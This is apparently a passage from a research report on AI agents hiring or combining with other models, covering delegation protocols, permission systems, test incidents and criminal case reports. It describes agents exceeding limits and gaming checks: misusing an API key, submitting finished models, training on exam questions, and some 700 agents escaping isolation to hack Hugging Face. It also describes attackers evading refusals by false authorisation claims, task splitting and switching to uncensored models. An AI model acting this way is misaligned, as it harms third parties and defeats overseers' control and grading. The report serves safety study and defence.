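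The tests also let attackers continue after any number of refusals. The three successful attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study each received between 801 and 1,236 refusals in 6,300 replies. A provider could notice that many refusals and close the account, at least if the attacker used only one. Nobody can ban users of an open-weight target this way. Only case reports can show how often real criminals get past refusals.

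Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could manipulate one another into breaking the rules of a task, which is related to dropping a refusal but not the same. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 7.9% and 16.8% within 15 rounds, which gives an idea of how much a limit on attempts could matter. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful messages as the best one found alone, but they made three times as many attacks.

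The attackers could remember earlier rounds, but the targets could not. In a smaller test on three tasks, attackers with this memory succeeded in 13 of 36 attacks, while attackers without it never succeeded. In another test, letting the target remember earlier rounds reduced successes from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. A provider that linked the attempts and blocked the account early might keep an attacker's success rate close to that of the first round.

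## Delegation between agents in products and marketplaces

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which models would work together. Some newer products leave part of this decision to an agent, which can look up another company's agent in a public directory, give it a task and receive the result. If payment between agents also becomes routine, a weak agent could find and hire a strong one without a person arranging it.

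### How one agent hires another

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe how such hiring could work on a large scale. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their framework is a proposal, but parts of it build on existing protocols, which are common formats that let programs from different companies work together. Suppose an agent is organising an office move and needs a translation of a Portuguese lease. It would go through these steps:

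1. It searches for a helper. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills and may give its prices.
2. It describes the task and collects bids. A sample bid in the paper offers to do a job in five minutes for five dollars, backed by a bond of 50 cents.
3. The two agents agree on a contract, which states what counts as finished work, how often the helper reports, and what the client owes if it cancels.
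4. The helper returns the translation. The client checks it or asks an outside auditor to do so.
5. The client releases the payment and signs a receipt, which becomes part of the helper's reputation.

Existing protocols are better at finding and paying helpers than at checking their work. In A2A, a task counts as complete once the helper marks it complete. Google's payment protocol, AP2, can prove that an agent's owner authorised a payment, but it doesn't verify the quality of the work.

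The translation agent might hire a specialist in property law. The agent organising the move has no contract with the specialist, so it must rely on the translation agent's signed reports about the specialist's work and may never learn which model did it.

Tomašev and colleagues list risks from both sides of such a deal. A helper could steal the client's data, return subtly false results or hide a flaw in a program it delivers. A client could assign illegal tasks, try to jailbreak the helper, or distill its abilities through a long series of jobs that look like ordinary business. Fake identities, price-fixing and malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent could harm the whole market. If most agents run on the same few models, many may fail at once.

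The paper also warns that splitting a task into pieces can get it past helpers that screen the tasks they receive. Some of its other advice would make this screening harder. It recommends splitting a task until the client can check every piece, and it notes that pieces needing little background suit less trusted helpers. This makes sense for quality and privacy, but it leaves each helper with less information about what the work is for. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that seem safe but are ambiguous in context, and a helper can only do this if it has enough context to notice the ambiguity.

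### Skill claims that buyers can't check

An agent card specifies how to send a request, but not how likely the answer is to be right. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that a listed skill is in effect a yes-or-no claim that nobody has verified. A careful agent and a careless one can publish the same card. The careless one may not be lying, since language models often misjudge their own competence.

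The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do, as with used cars. In Mittal's simulation, good agents are right 92% of the time and bad ones 55%. If half the agents are good and buyers can't tell them apart, buyers can expect an agent to be right only 73.5% of the time, and they pay accordingly. The owner of a good agent spends more on careful work but earns no more than the others, and eventually stops. Reliability fell to 55% within a few rounds. Mittal chose these percentages and no language model took part, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't show how fast a real market would decline.

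Unreliable agents do more damage in a chain. If three agents each do their part correctly 85% of the time, independently of one another, and the final result is right only when all three parts are, it will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the agents always failed on the same jobs, the result would be right 85% of the time, and if they never failed on the same job, only 55%. Models with similar training often fail on the same inputs, so the real figure may be higher than 61%, but this also makes them less useful for checking each other's work.

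Mittal suggests three remedies from economics. Sellers could publish dated test results that others can reproduce, buyers could test an agent on a task whose answer they already know, and the market could keep records of past work. These remedies help only if pretending to be good costs a seller more than it earns and honest sellers can still afford the tests. The records would have to expire whenever a seller changes the model behind its card.

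*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents carry a digitally signed credential for every skill they advertise. A client could then check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this agent, whether the agent has the permissions the skill needs, and whether the credential is still valid. This would help against fraud, and the paper cites an earlier attack that involved more than 824 malicious skills for agents. But the paper also claims that an agent could no longer advertise abilities it lacks. That goes too far, because none of these checks measures how well the agent does the work.

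A weak agent looking for a stronger one would therefore currently find an open market unreliable. Buying access to a well-known model directly from its developer is simpler. Better evidence of agents' skill would make these markets more useful to honest clients, but also to anyone who wants to pair a weak agent with a strong one for a harmful purpose.

### Experimental markets

Researchers have begun to test how agents behave in markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. The best models came close to the best possible outcomes when search worked ideally, but results became much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better one.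 An agent that chooses helpers this way wouldn't reliably find the most capable one, even if all the agent cards were accurate.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Claude agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* negotiated over real goods for 69 employees during a week in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment that Anthropic kept secret from the participants, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. Those with Opus got better deals, and those with Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage. Clients may therefore find it hard to judge an agent's ability even after it has worked for them.

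Unlike in those two markets, the agents in *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) traded the work of AI models. The experiment had 25 agents, running on five fairly cheap models including Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and 234 tasks such as analysing data and editing documents. No agent could do its own tasks, so each had to post them, compare bids and choose a contractor. The contractor then started a temporary worker to do the job and chose how strong a model the worker would use.

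Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an agent hiring a stronger model, but the payment rules gave contractors a reason to economise. They paid for the worker out of their fee and kept the rest. They also received at least half the agreed price however bad the result was, while the client decided whether to pay the remainder. A stronger worker was therefore worth its cost only if it saved enough effort or if better work brought in enough extra money. Over time, some agents specialised in posting tasks and others in doing them, and disagreements about payment persisted. The tasks were ordinary, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would hire a stronger model to get around a restriction.

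Groups of agents may also improve without hiring a stronger member. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market where agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. It suggests that better coordination rules, as well as better models, can make a group more capable.

There appears to be no public case of a restricted agent hiring a stronger one on a marketplace to get past its limits. In tests, agents have used other models without permission, but they didn't need a marketplace. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such hiring doesn't happen, because these markets are new and the seller's records might show only an ordinary job. Hiring may also be unnecessary, since a person who wants a weak agent to get help from a stronger model can open an account with that model's developer and give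 the agent the password.

### Permissions can shrink while ability grows

Much of the work on safe delegation is about authority, meaning what an agent's owner permits it to do, such as reading a folder or sending an email. Authority is easy to confuse with a model's ability because security researchers often call a permission a "capability".

A common rule is that a sub-agent may hold only a subset of its parent's permissions. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a program that enforces this rule by checking every action before an agent can carry it out. Each agent has a grant, which lists the purpose of its work, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels of delegation may follow. A sub-agent's purpose must fall within its parent's, and the rest of its grant must satisfy

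data(child) ⊆ data(parent),
operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent),
destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent),
depth(child) < depth(parent),

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the owner cancels the parent's grant, all the grants below it end too.

In the paper's main example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and has a sub-agent do the formatting. The sub-agent's grant lets it rearrange the text and return it to the user, but not send it anywhere else. Someone has hidden an instruction in the contract to send certain clauses to an outside address. The sub-agent might follow the instruction, but DelegateGuard blocks the message because the address isn't in the grant.

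This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which was poor in the tests. Two small open-weight models tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. In longer conversations, it reduced leaks from 38 of 45 cases to 9, all in a code-review task whose legitimate output was public. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent such leaks if it ignores the content of messages, because it has to treat a harmless comment and a secret alike when both go to the same permitted destination. The original grant must also be right. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

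Zou and colleagues would put the same rule into signed credentials, so that a later mistake in a company's settings couldn't give an agent additional permissions. When two agents work together, their session would have only the permissions

S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B),

that is, those which both agents hold and the responding agent's own policy also allows. InterSAGE is a design without performance tests, while DelegateGuard is a working prototype.

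Neither system limits how capable a sub-agent may be. Suppose an office assistant runs on a cheap model and may read and edit all the supply spreadsheets and send emails to staff. Its manager asks how much printer paper the office will need next year, but the assistant keeps getting the seasonal pattern wrong. It starts a sub-agent on a much stronger model and lets it read one spreadsheet. The sub-agent can't edit the file, send emails or delegate further. It works out a suitable formula and returns it. The assistant then enters the formula and emails the forecast to the manager.

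The sub-agent had far fewer permissions than the assistant, so the delegation followed the rule. But the sub-agent was the stronger model, and the pair combined its ability with the assistant's authority to produce a forecast the assistant couldn't have made alone. Anthropic's advisor tool combines two models in much the same way.

Permissions can limit an agent's ability only if the owner treats access to a stronger model as a permission. DelegateGuard could probably support this, since it requires an approved destination for messages containing protected data. If the owner leaves the stronger model off the list of approved destinations and blocks all other network connections, the agent can't consult it. Once the model is on the list, DelegateGuard doesn't check what the agent asks it. The list also doesn't stop an owner who wants the agent to get help, because the owner decides what goes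 on it.

### Certification tiers

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes that agents earn permissions by passing tests of how well they follow constraints, whether they resist made-up claims, and how they respond to pressure in ethical dilemmas. Each result would correspond to a tier, and the agent would receive the lowest of the three, so strength in one area couldn't make up for weakness in another. Higher tiers would allow larger budgets and riskier actions, from small pre-approved jobs to negotiating contracts and starting sub-agents. An agent's certification would lose value over time, and the agent would face random retests.

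An agent may delegate a task only to an agent that has itself earned the tier the task requires. It remains liable for the other agent's violations and must record the delegation. The tier of a whole chain is that of its lowest member:

tier(chain) = min(tier(A₁), …, tier(Aₘ)).

A chain of agents with tiers 4, 2 and 3 may therefore do only tasks that require tier 2 or lower. Baxi proves that agents with different weaknesses can't reach a higher tier by working together. The proof is valid, but the result follows almost immediately from how Baxi defines a chain's tier.

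The rule limits a chain's permissions but not its abilities. Tiers measure robustness, which Baxi argues is nearly unrelated to ability. If so, a tier-2 agent might be extremely capable, and a much weaker tier-2 agent could hire it. The chain would stay at tier 2 but could solve far harder problems than the weaker agent could alone. Gu and Lin showed, using teams with very small sub-agents, that a team's ability is not the minimum of its members' abilities.

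Baxi's evidence that robustness and ability are unrelated is weak. For example, the correlation of 0.083 between resistance to made-up claims and model size comes from only nine models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Either way, the chain rule doesn't limit ability, because the tiers don't measure it.

Tiers could still prevent some harm. A spending limit caps the money a chain of agents can lose, however capable the agents are. The rule would be less effective against decomposition, because someone could submit each piece of a high-tier task as a separate contract, and each contract might require only a low tier.

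Baxi also wrongly claims to prove that the safety of the whole economy can't fall as more agents join. The paper defines overall safety as the average robustness of all agents, weighted by the money each has at stake. If one agent has robustness 0.9 and $100 at stake, and a newcomer has robustness 0.5 and $10 at stake, the average drops from 0.9 to about 0.86. The proof shows only that the newcomer's contribution isn't negative, which isn't enough to keep an average from falling.

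### When a cheaper agent does the reading

Delegation can also make a strong model less reliable. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this in two widely used programming tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both let a strong model hand work to cheaper sub-agents, usually to save money.

The researchers invented 180 facts, such as who had designed a certain device, and stored records of them among other files. They then added forged records that supported a wrong answer. Most forgeries could be recognized because they had an impossible date and lacked a line that every genuine record contained. The genuine record stayed in place, so a careful reader could still find the right answer. The researchers counted an error only if the model had answered correctly without the forgery.

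In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the lead agent and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 was the sub-agent. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol was the lead agent and GPT-5.6-terra was the sub-agent. The table shows the number of errors in 180 cases. A dash means that Wang and Mannby report no test.

| Tool | Forgery | Strong model reads | Cheaper model works alone | Strong model delegates to cheaper one | Strong model delegates to its equal |
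|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Note from a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Several kinds combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex | Note from a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Several kinds combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Several sources repeating the error | 0 | – | 0 | – |

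The best-known figures, 75 errors for Claude Code and 44 for Codex, come from different kinds of forgery, so they don't show which tool is safer. In both cases, the strong model made at most one error when it read the files itself. Errors almost disappeared when the sub-agent was as strong as the leader, and there were none when the files contained no forgery, so delegation alone wasn't the cause. A safety test of Opus 5 alone would have missed nearly all of this problem.

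The title of the paper is still too sweeping. With the combined forgeries, Claude Code made 75 errors while Haiku alone made 136, so the system was safer than its weakest agent. Wang and Mannby report only two errors in 1,080 runs in which strong models read the files themselves, but this total leaves out the forgeries that often fooled strong models too. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the correction notice in 172 of 180 cases with no weaker model involved. The researchers also forced the leading models to delegate, so the results don't show how often such errors occur when the models can choose whether to delegate.

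Much of the damage may come from what the sub-agent leaves out of its report. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it noticed every time that the forged record's origin was missing. Haiku's reports mentioned this in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus went wrong in 21 of those 96 cases (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). However, the same omission didn't predict errors with the archivist's note, so it can't be the whole explanation. The attack also failed in a code repository, perhaps because the leading model could check a claim with a single search.

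Simple precautions reduced errors in a smaller test with 40 cases. The system made 15 errors without them, three when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and one when the researchers warned that the files might be unreliable. It made none when the strong model had to read the record itself, but that gives up part of the saving that makes delegation attractive.

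## Test incidents in which agents turned to other models or agents unasked

In two tests reported in 2026, agents turned to other models or agents without permission. In the first, agents had to train a small model, and a few took forbidden shortcuts. In the second, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company.

### PostTrainBench

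*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do post-training, which is part of an AI developer's job. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven exams in subjects such as mathematics and coding, internet access, and ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU). It had to train the model to score as high as possible on that exam.

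The overall result is a weighted average of the seven exam scores, in which the weight of exam i is proportional to

1 / (officialᵢ − baseᵢ),

where "official" is the score of the developer's own finished version. Exams on which normal post-training achieves little therefore count for more. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official versions. In the version of *PostTrainBench* for the ICML conference, the best agent reached 27.9%. The agents evidently found the task hard, since the base models scored 18.1% without any training if their prompts included a few worked examples.

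The agents could choose their own methods, within some limits. They were not allowed to train on the exam questions, change the grading program, or train any model except the one provided. The rules explicitly banned downloading the finished version of that model, and agents had to submit a model they had trained themselves. For some exams, the grading program used an OpenAI model, so the researchers supplied an access key, a code that lets a program use a paid service. They told the agents not to use the key for anything else.

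Rank and colleagues document one run in which an agent broke that last rule. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for creative writing. After about two and a half hours, it noted that the rules didn't allow it to generate training data with OpenAI's models. Several training attempts then produced garbled text. At about hour seven, it had GPT-4o mini write training examples, without mentioning the rule again. It used the key it had received for grading, whereas the paper's abstract mentions keys that agents "find". The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could take into account.

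GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, was almost certainly weaker than the agent that called it, but it only had to write better than the half-trained Qwen model. The agent could have written the examples itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in another run, so using GPT-4o mini probably saved the agent work without giving it a new ability.

After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model, the official version of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and admitted this in a comment in its script. A Claude agent had also downloaded a finished model in an earlier round, which had simpler instructions. In another run, Claude considered using the official version, but reread the rule and went back to the base model. The finished models were far weaker than the agents. Submitting one may earn a good score, but it doesn't make an agent better at training models.

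Both kinds of breach were rare. The first version's results cover 22 combinations of model and surrounding software. Ten were run three times on each of the 28 pairings of base model and exam, and the other 12 once, for a total of 1,176 runs. One misuse of the key and one substituted model would be less than 0.2% of these. The key may have been misused more often, though, because the AI judge that checked the runs for cheating was instructed to look only for the use of forbidden models and for exam questions in the training data.

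Training on the exam questions was more common. In checks on newly added agents, the judge flagged this 23 times, including 12 times in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a correlation between ability and rule-breaking, but their evidence is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no flags, while Kimi K2.5 came fifteenth and cheated in the most varied ways.

Clear rules seem to help. Rank and colleagues report, without giving figures, that agents used the key to generate data much less often once the instructions banned it. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. By contrast, *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that agents it calls "unconstrained" cheated in four of five runs modelled on PostTrainBench. These five runs, with different models and time limits, are too few to estimate a rate.

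### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on closed environments to keep the agents off the internet and, in these tests, away from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

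Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research published the same report, so the two versions don't independently confirm each other. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. That model was one of those involved in the incidents, and it often made mistakes.

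OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents communicated through a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. Much of their joint work aimed to make the automatic grading accept answers they hadn't reached legitimately. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

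Most of the attackers were looking for information about the test. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in learning about the grading or getting access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers. An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators didn't check its work in detail. The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores much, because many already had the right answer. They believed that OpenAI would also check how they got it, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

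### Help from peers

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to Sol. Models of similar size can differ in ability, and some Sol agents benefited from the others' discoveries. One used a login credential from the shared messages to read protected data. But an agent that asked this group for help was nearly always asking another copy of its own model.

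Other copies could still offer more time and information. The main exchange began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas. About ten hours later, a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget made contact, and the first agent sent over its notes. Nobody at OpenAI had arranged for the newer agent to delegate work, but during its active periods it gave out about a tenth of all the assignments in the group. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that came from it, in some cases through other agents.

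METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. These included shared tools and information about the grading. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A lone agent would have gained nothing from an experiment that ended its run, because it could no longer use the result.

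The break-in at Hugging Face isn't on METR's list of these milestones, so a single agent might have managed it. The group also didn't find a general way to get its answers accepted during the period METR studied. METR acknowledges it can't easily tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Jones and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having one model do every part of a task. A comparable control here would give separate agents the same total computing time but no contact with one another.

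Even without that control, the incident shows that a developer who tests agents only one at a time could underestimate what hundreds of copies can do when they share discoveries. OpenAI expects criminals to use such groups deliberately.

The agents also influenced what others were willing to do. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its instructions covered only the practice target, not Hugging Face. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. When a different agent asked whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, a peer objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the agent accepted the objection. Some agents called the attack unethical and stayed out, but among 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

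### Whether agents seek help unprompted

No one told the agents in these cases to get help in the way they did. However, OpenAI trains its models to start sub-agents and share work with them through an official tool, and it had trained the research model specifically for persistence and collaboration. The company believes the models carried this behaviour over to situations where the tool was switched off.

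There were signs of this before July. During a training run in May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. METR notes reports of similar channels among other companies' agents.

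Failure seems to make agents much more likely to look for help. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

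Agents that could reason for longer also joined more often. In PostTrainBench, the misuse of the key and Kimi K2.5's substitution also came after hours or repeated rounds of failed training.

Weaker agents might seek help more often because they fail more often, but they might also be less able to find it. The agents at OpenAI were highly capable hackers and used that skill to reach other agents and outside systems. Neither case tested how an agent's ability affects how often it seeks help, or whether an agent would choose a stronger model if it could reach one. The helpers in PostTrainBench were weaker than the agents, and those at OpenAI were mostly their equals.

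In both cases, the agents were trying to do their assigned tasks and failing, and refusals weren't the main obstacle. So we can't infer from these cases whether an agent that refuses a task would pass it to a less restricted model. Such an agent would also need a different reason to do so, since handing over work it had judged harmful wouldn't prevent the harm.

OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to how often agents would seek unauthorised help in ordinary use. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents joined the exchange of messages. Many of the others may never have discovered it, so the share that would have joined if all had known about it could be much higher. But the test combined impossible tasks with unusually long runs and reduced safeguards, which few customers would encounter together.

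After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. METR thinks that cybersecurity classifiers, which were missing during the incident, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Safeguards on each model might therefore have prevented much of the attack, even though the agents worked as a group.

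## Case reports of people using several models for crime

The agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a test. People have also used AI models to commit crimes deliberately, and in 2026 security companies and AI developers published several reports of such cases. In some of them, people used more than one model. Investigators usually found the evidence by chance and couldn't run laboratory controls, so it is often unclear how much each model contributed. But the reports provide evidence about what people choose to do when they have several models available, which the experiments didn't test.

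### Combining models and switching models

Someone who uses two models may be combining them or switching between them. Combining means both models contribute to the same result. For example, a museum might have a strong model research an exhibition and a weak one write the labels. Switching means one model takes over work that another would otherwise have done. If the strong model declined to discuss a violent painting, the museum might have a second model do all the work on that painting.

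A person who switches models after a refusal has only the second model's ability for that piece of work. The refusal has reduced the danger if the second model is weaker, but has only delayed the person if the two are equally able. Combining models is a more serious problem for safeguards on single models, because the person benefits from the abilities of both.

None of the case reports shows how well the weaker model would have done by itself, which is the baseline Jones and colleagues used to measure this benefit.

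### Talos and Acronis

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' computers. The logs record what people asked AI tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to do. Talos found that safeguards "did not provide much protection" and that most attackers got past them without sophisticated methods. Some spread their work over several sessions.

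In most of the cases Talos describes, the attacker didn't need a second model because the first one did what they wanted. One operator, who knew little about programming, seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted software for flooding websites with traffic. The model eventually raised repeated objections, but only after it had written the basic software.

Another operator, a Spanish speaker, wanted an agent to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, and the operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which Talos says worked "quickly and effectively". The agent then went through a list of targets by itself. It copied at least one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

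This was a switch from one model to another, since Talos doesn't report that the first model contributed anything to the attacks. Talos also doesn't say how capable the uncensored model was. If it was nearly as capable as the first, the refusal only delayed the operator.

*BOSSAI*, published in November 2026 by another security company, Acronis, gives a more favourable picture of safeguards. A lone operator in Taiwan used 12 AI agents with different roles to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data. Commercial models helped the operator build the infrastructure for the attacks, but refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and lectured the operator on the law.

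The operator therefore fell back on local models with their refusals removed. These were less effective, ran on limited computing power and made many mistakes, which created more work for the operator. The operator had also told the agents not to ask for guidance, and they skipped some potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they classed these as outside their task.

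The operator had switched to weaker models for the attacks themselves, but the agents kept using infrastructure that the commercial models had helped to build. The operation as a whole therefore combined models, in a division of labour close to the one in Jones and colleagues' experiments. How much the strong models added is unknown. The operator also used open-source security testing platforms, which anyone can download, and these may have supplied much of what the local models lacked.

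### Why the two reports differ

Talos and Acronis seem to disagree about how useful unrestricted models are, but each compares those models with something different. The operator in Talos's report had been arguing with a model that refused to do the work, and nearly any model that complied would have been faster. Acronis seems to compare the local models with commercial ones on tasks the commercial ones don't refuse. The targets also differed, and a small app inside a messaging service is probably easier to attack than a bank. An unrestricted model could therefore be good enough for one operator but not the other.

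The disagreement about refusals is harder to explain. The commercial models in Acronis's case repeatedly asked for proof that the work was legal and refused without it. Acronis says it isn't clear whether false proof would have changed their answers. Talos found many cases in which a model accepted an unverified claim of permission, but it also recorded refusals. In 64 sessions with one Brazilian operator, a model asked for written authorisation before one attack and refused to help with a deception, but helped with other attacks after a short assurance.

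Anthropic reported similar inconsistency in its September 2026 report on misuse of Claude. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but refused less consistently when the operator broke the work into parts. How often a model refuses therefore depends heavily on how the person presents the request, and the operator Acronis studied may have been worse at presenting requests than most of those in Talos's logs.

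Lawfare describes an intruder who used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but the intruder still got all the requests through. Lawfare warns against concluding that safeguards don't work, since legitimate security testing and criminal hacking can look identical without more context.

Anyone whose request is refused by one model can easily find another. Alger (2026) reports in Security Magazine that the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored". People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. The download count is weak evidence of criminal use, because researchers and hobbyists also use such models and one person may download a model many times. The labels also don't indicate how capable the models are, and capability was the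 main problem for the operator in Taiwan.

### The groups CrowdStrike studied

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises an October 2026 WIRED report on four hacking groups that the security company CrowdStrike had investigated. The groups carried out their attacks between May and August, mostly with versions of Claude and in some cases with DeepSeek's open-weight models. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by falsely claiming that the work was authorised.

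One group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations and targeted Argentine health care. It used Claude Opus 4.5, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A "Supervisor" agent directed the attacks and an "Executor" agent carried them out. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, but also made some use of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat. It accessed Claude through a Chinese proxy service that could fall back on other AI tools.

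The supervisor and executor resemble the strong lead model and cheap sub-agents in Gu and Lin's Delegent. If different models ran the two agents, the group was combining models, but Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's story doesn't specify which model ran each. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said the groups took advantage of differences between the models' safeguards, which vary even among models from one company. That reason points more towards switching between models than combining them. He also said that using older models wherever possible saves money, as it does for legitimate businesses.

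There is little sign that these groups needed to use a strong model's harmless answers to help a weak one. They had persuaded Claude to take part in the attacks directly, so they had less reason to combine it with another model.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) later described a larger campaign, in which a group the company links to China used the agent framework ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. These findings are CrowdStrike's own, and the published accounts cite no confirmation from a government or a victim. The group may have combined the two models or switched between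 them.

The reports also differ on how much the attackers' own skill matters. Talos found that skill largely determined what people achieved with AI, and that novices ended up with tools they could hardly maintain. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. In CrowdStrike's investigation, the two less skilled groups still compromised several targets, but mostly because of basic, preventable security failures. These findings are compatible if AI lets nearly everyone carry out easy attacks, while harder ones still need an expert. Getting several models to work together may still take skill.

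### The cases Anthropic found

Anthropic's report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives the most detail on what different models did. Only one of the cases, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos. The table shows six cases in which people combined Claude with another model or switched models.

| Operation | What Claude did | What the other model did | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
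| Dating apps that hid their use of AI | Talked to users as invented people | Suggested replies to paid workers; a third model made profile pictures | Combined |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Wrote stories and descriptions of images | Probably made the images | Combined |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Built the software | Ran locally inside the finished system | Combined |
| Chinese software for planning attacks on air defences | Built the software | Ran on the developer's network, connected to the software | Combined |
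| Covert AI service for virus researchers | Helped build the service and edit research documents | Answered requests that Claude would refuse | Switched for some requests |
| Bird flu research | Older, weaker Claude models helped with planning and data | None reported | Switched to weaker models |

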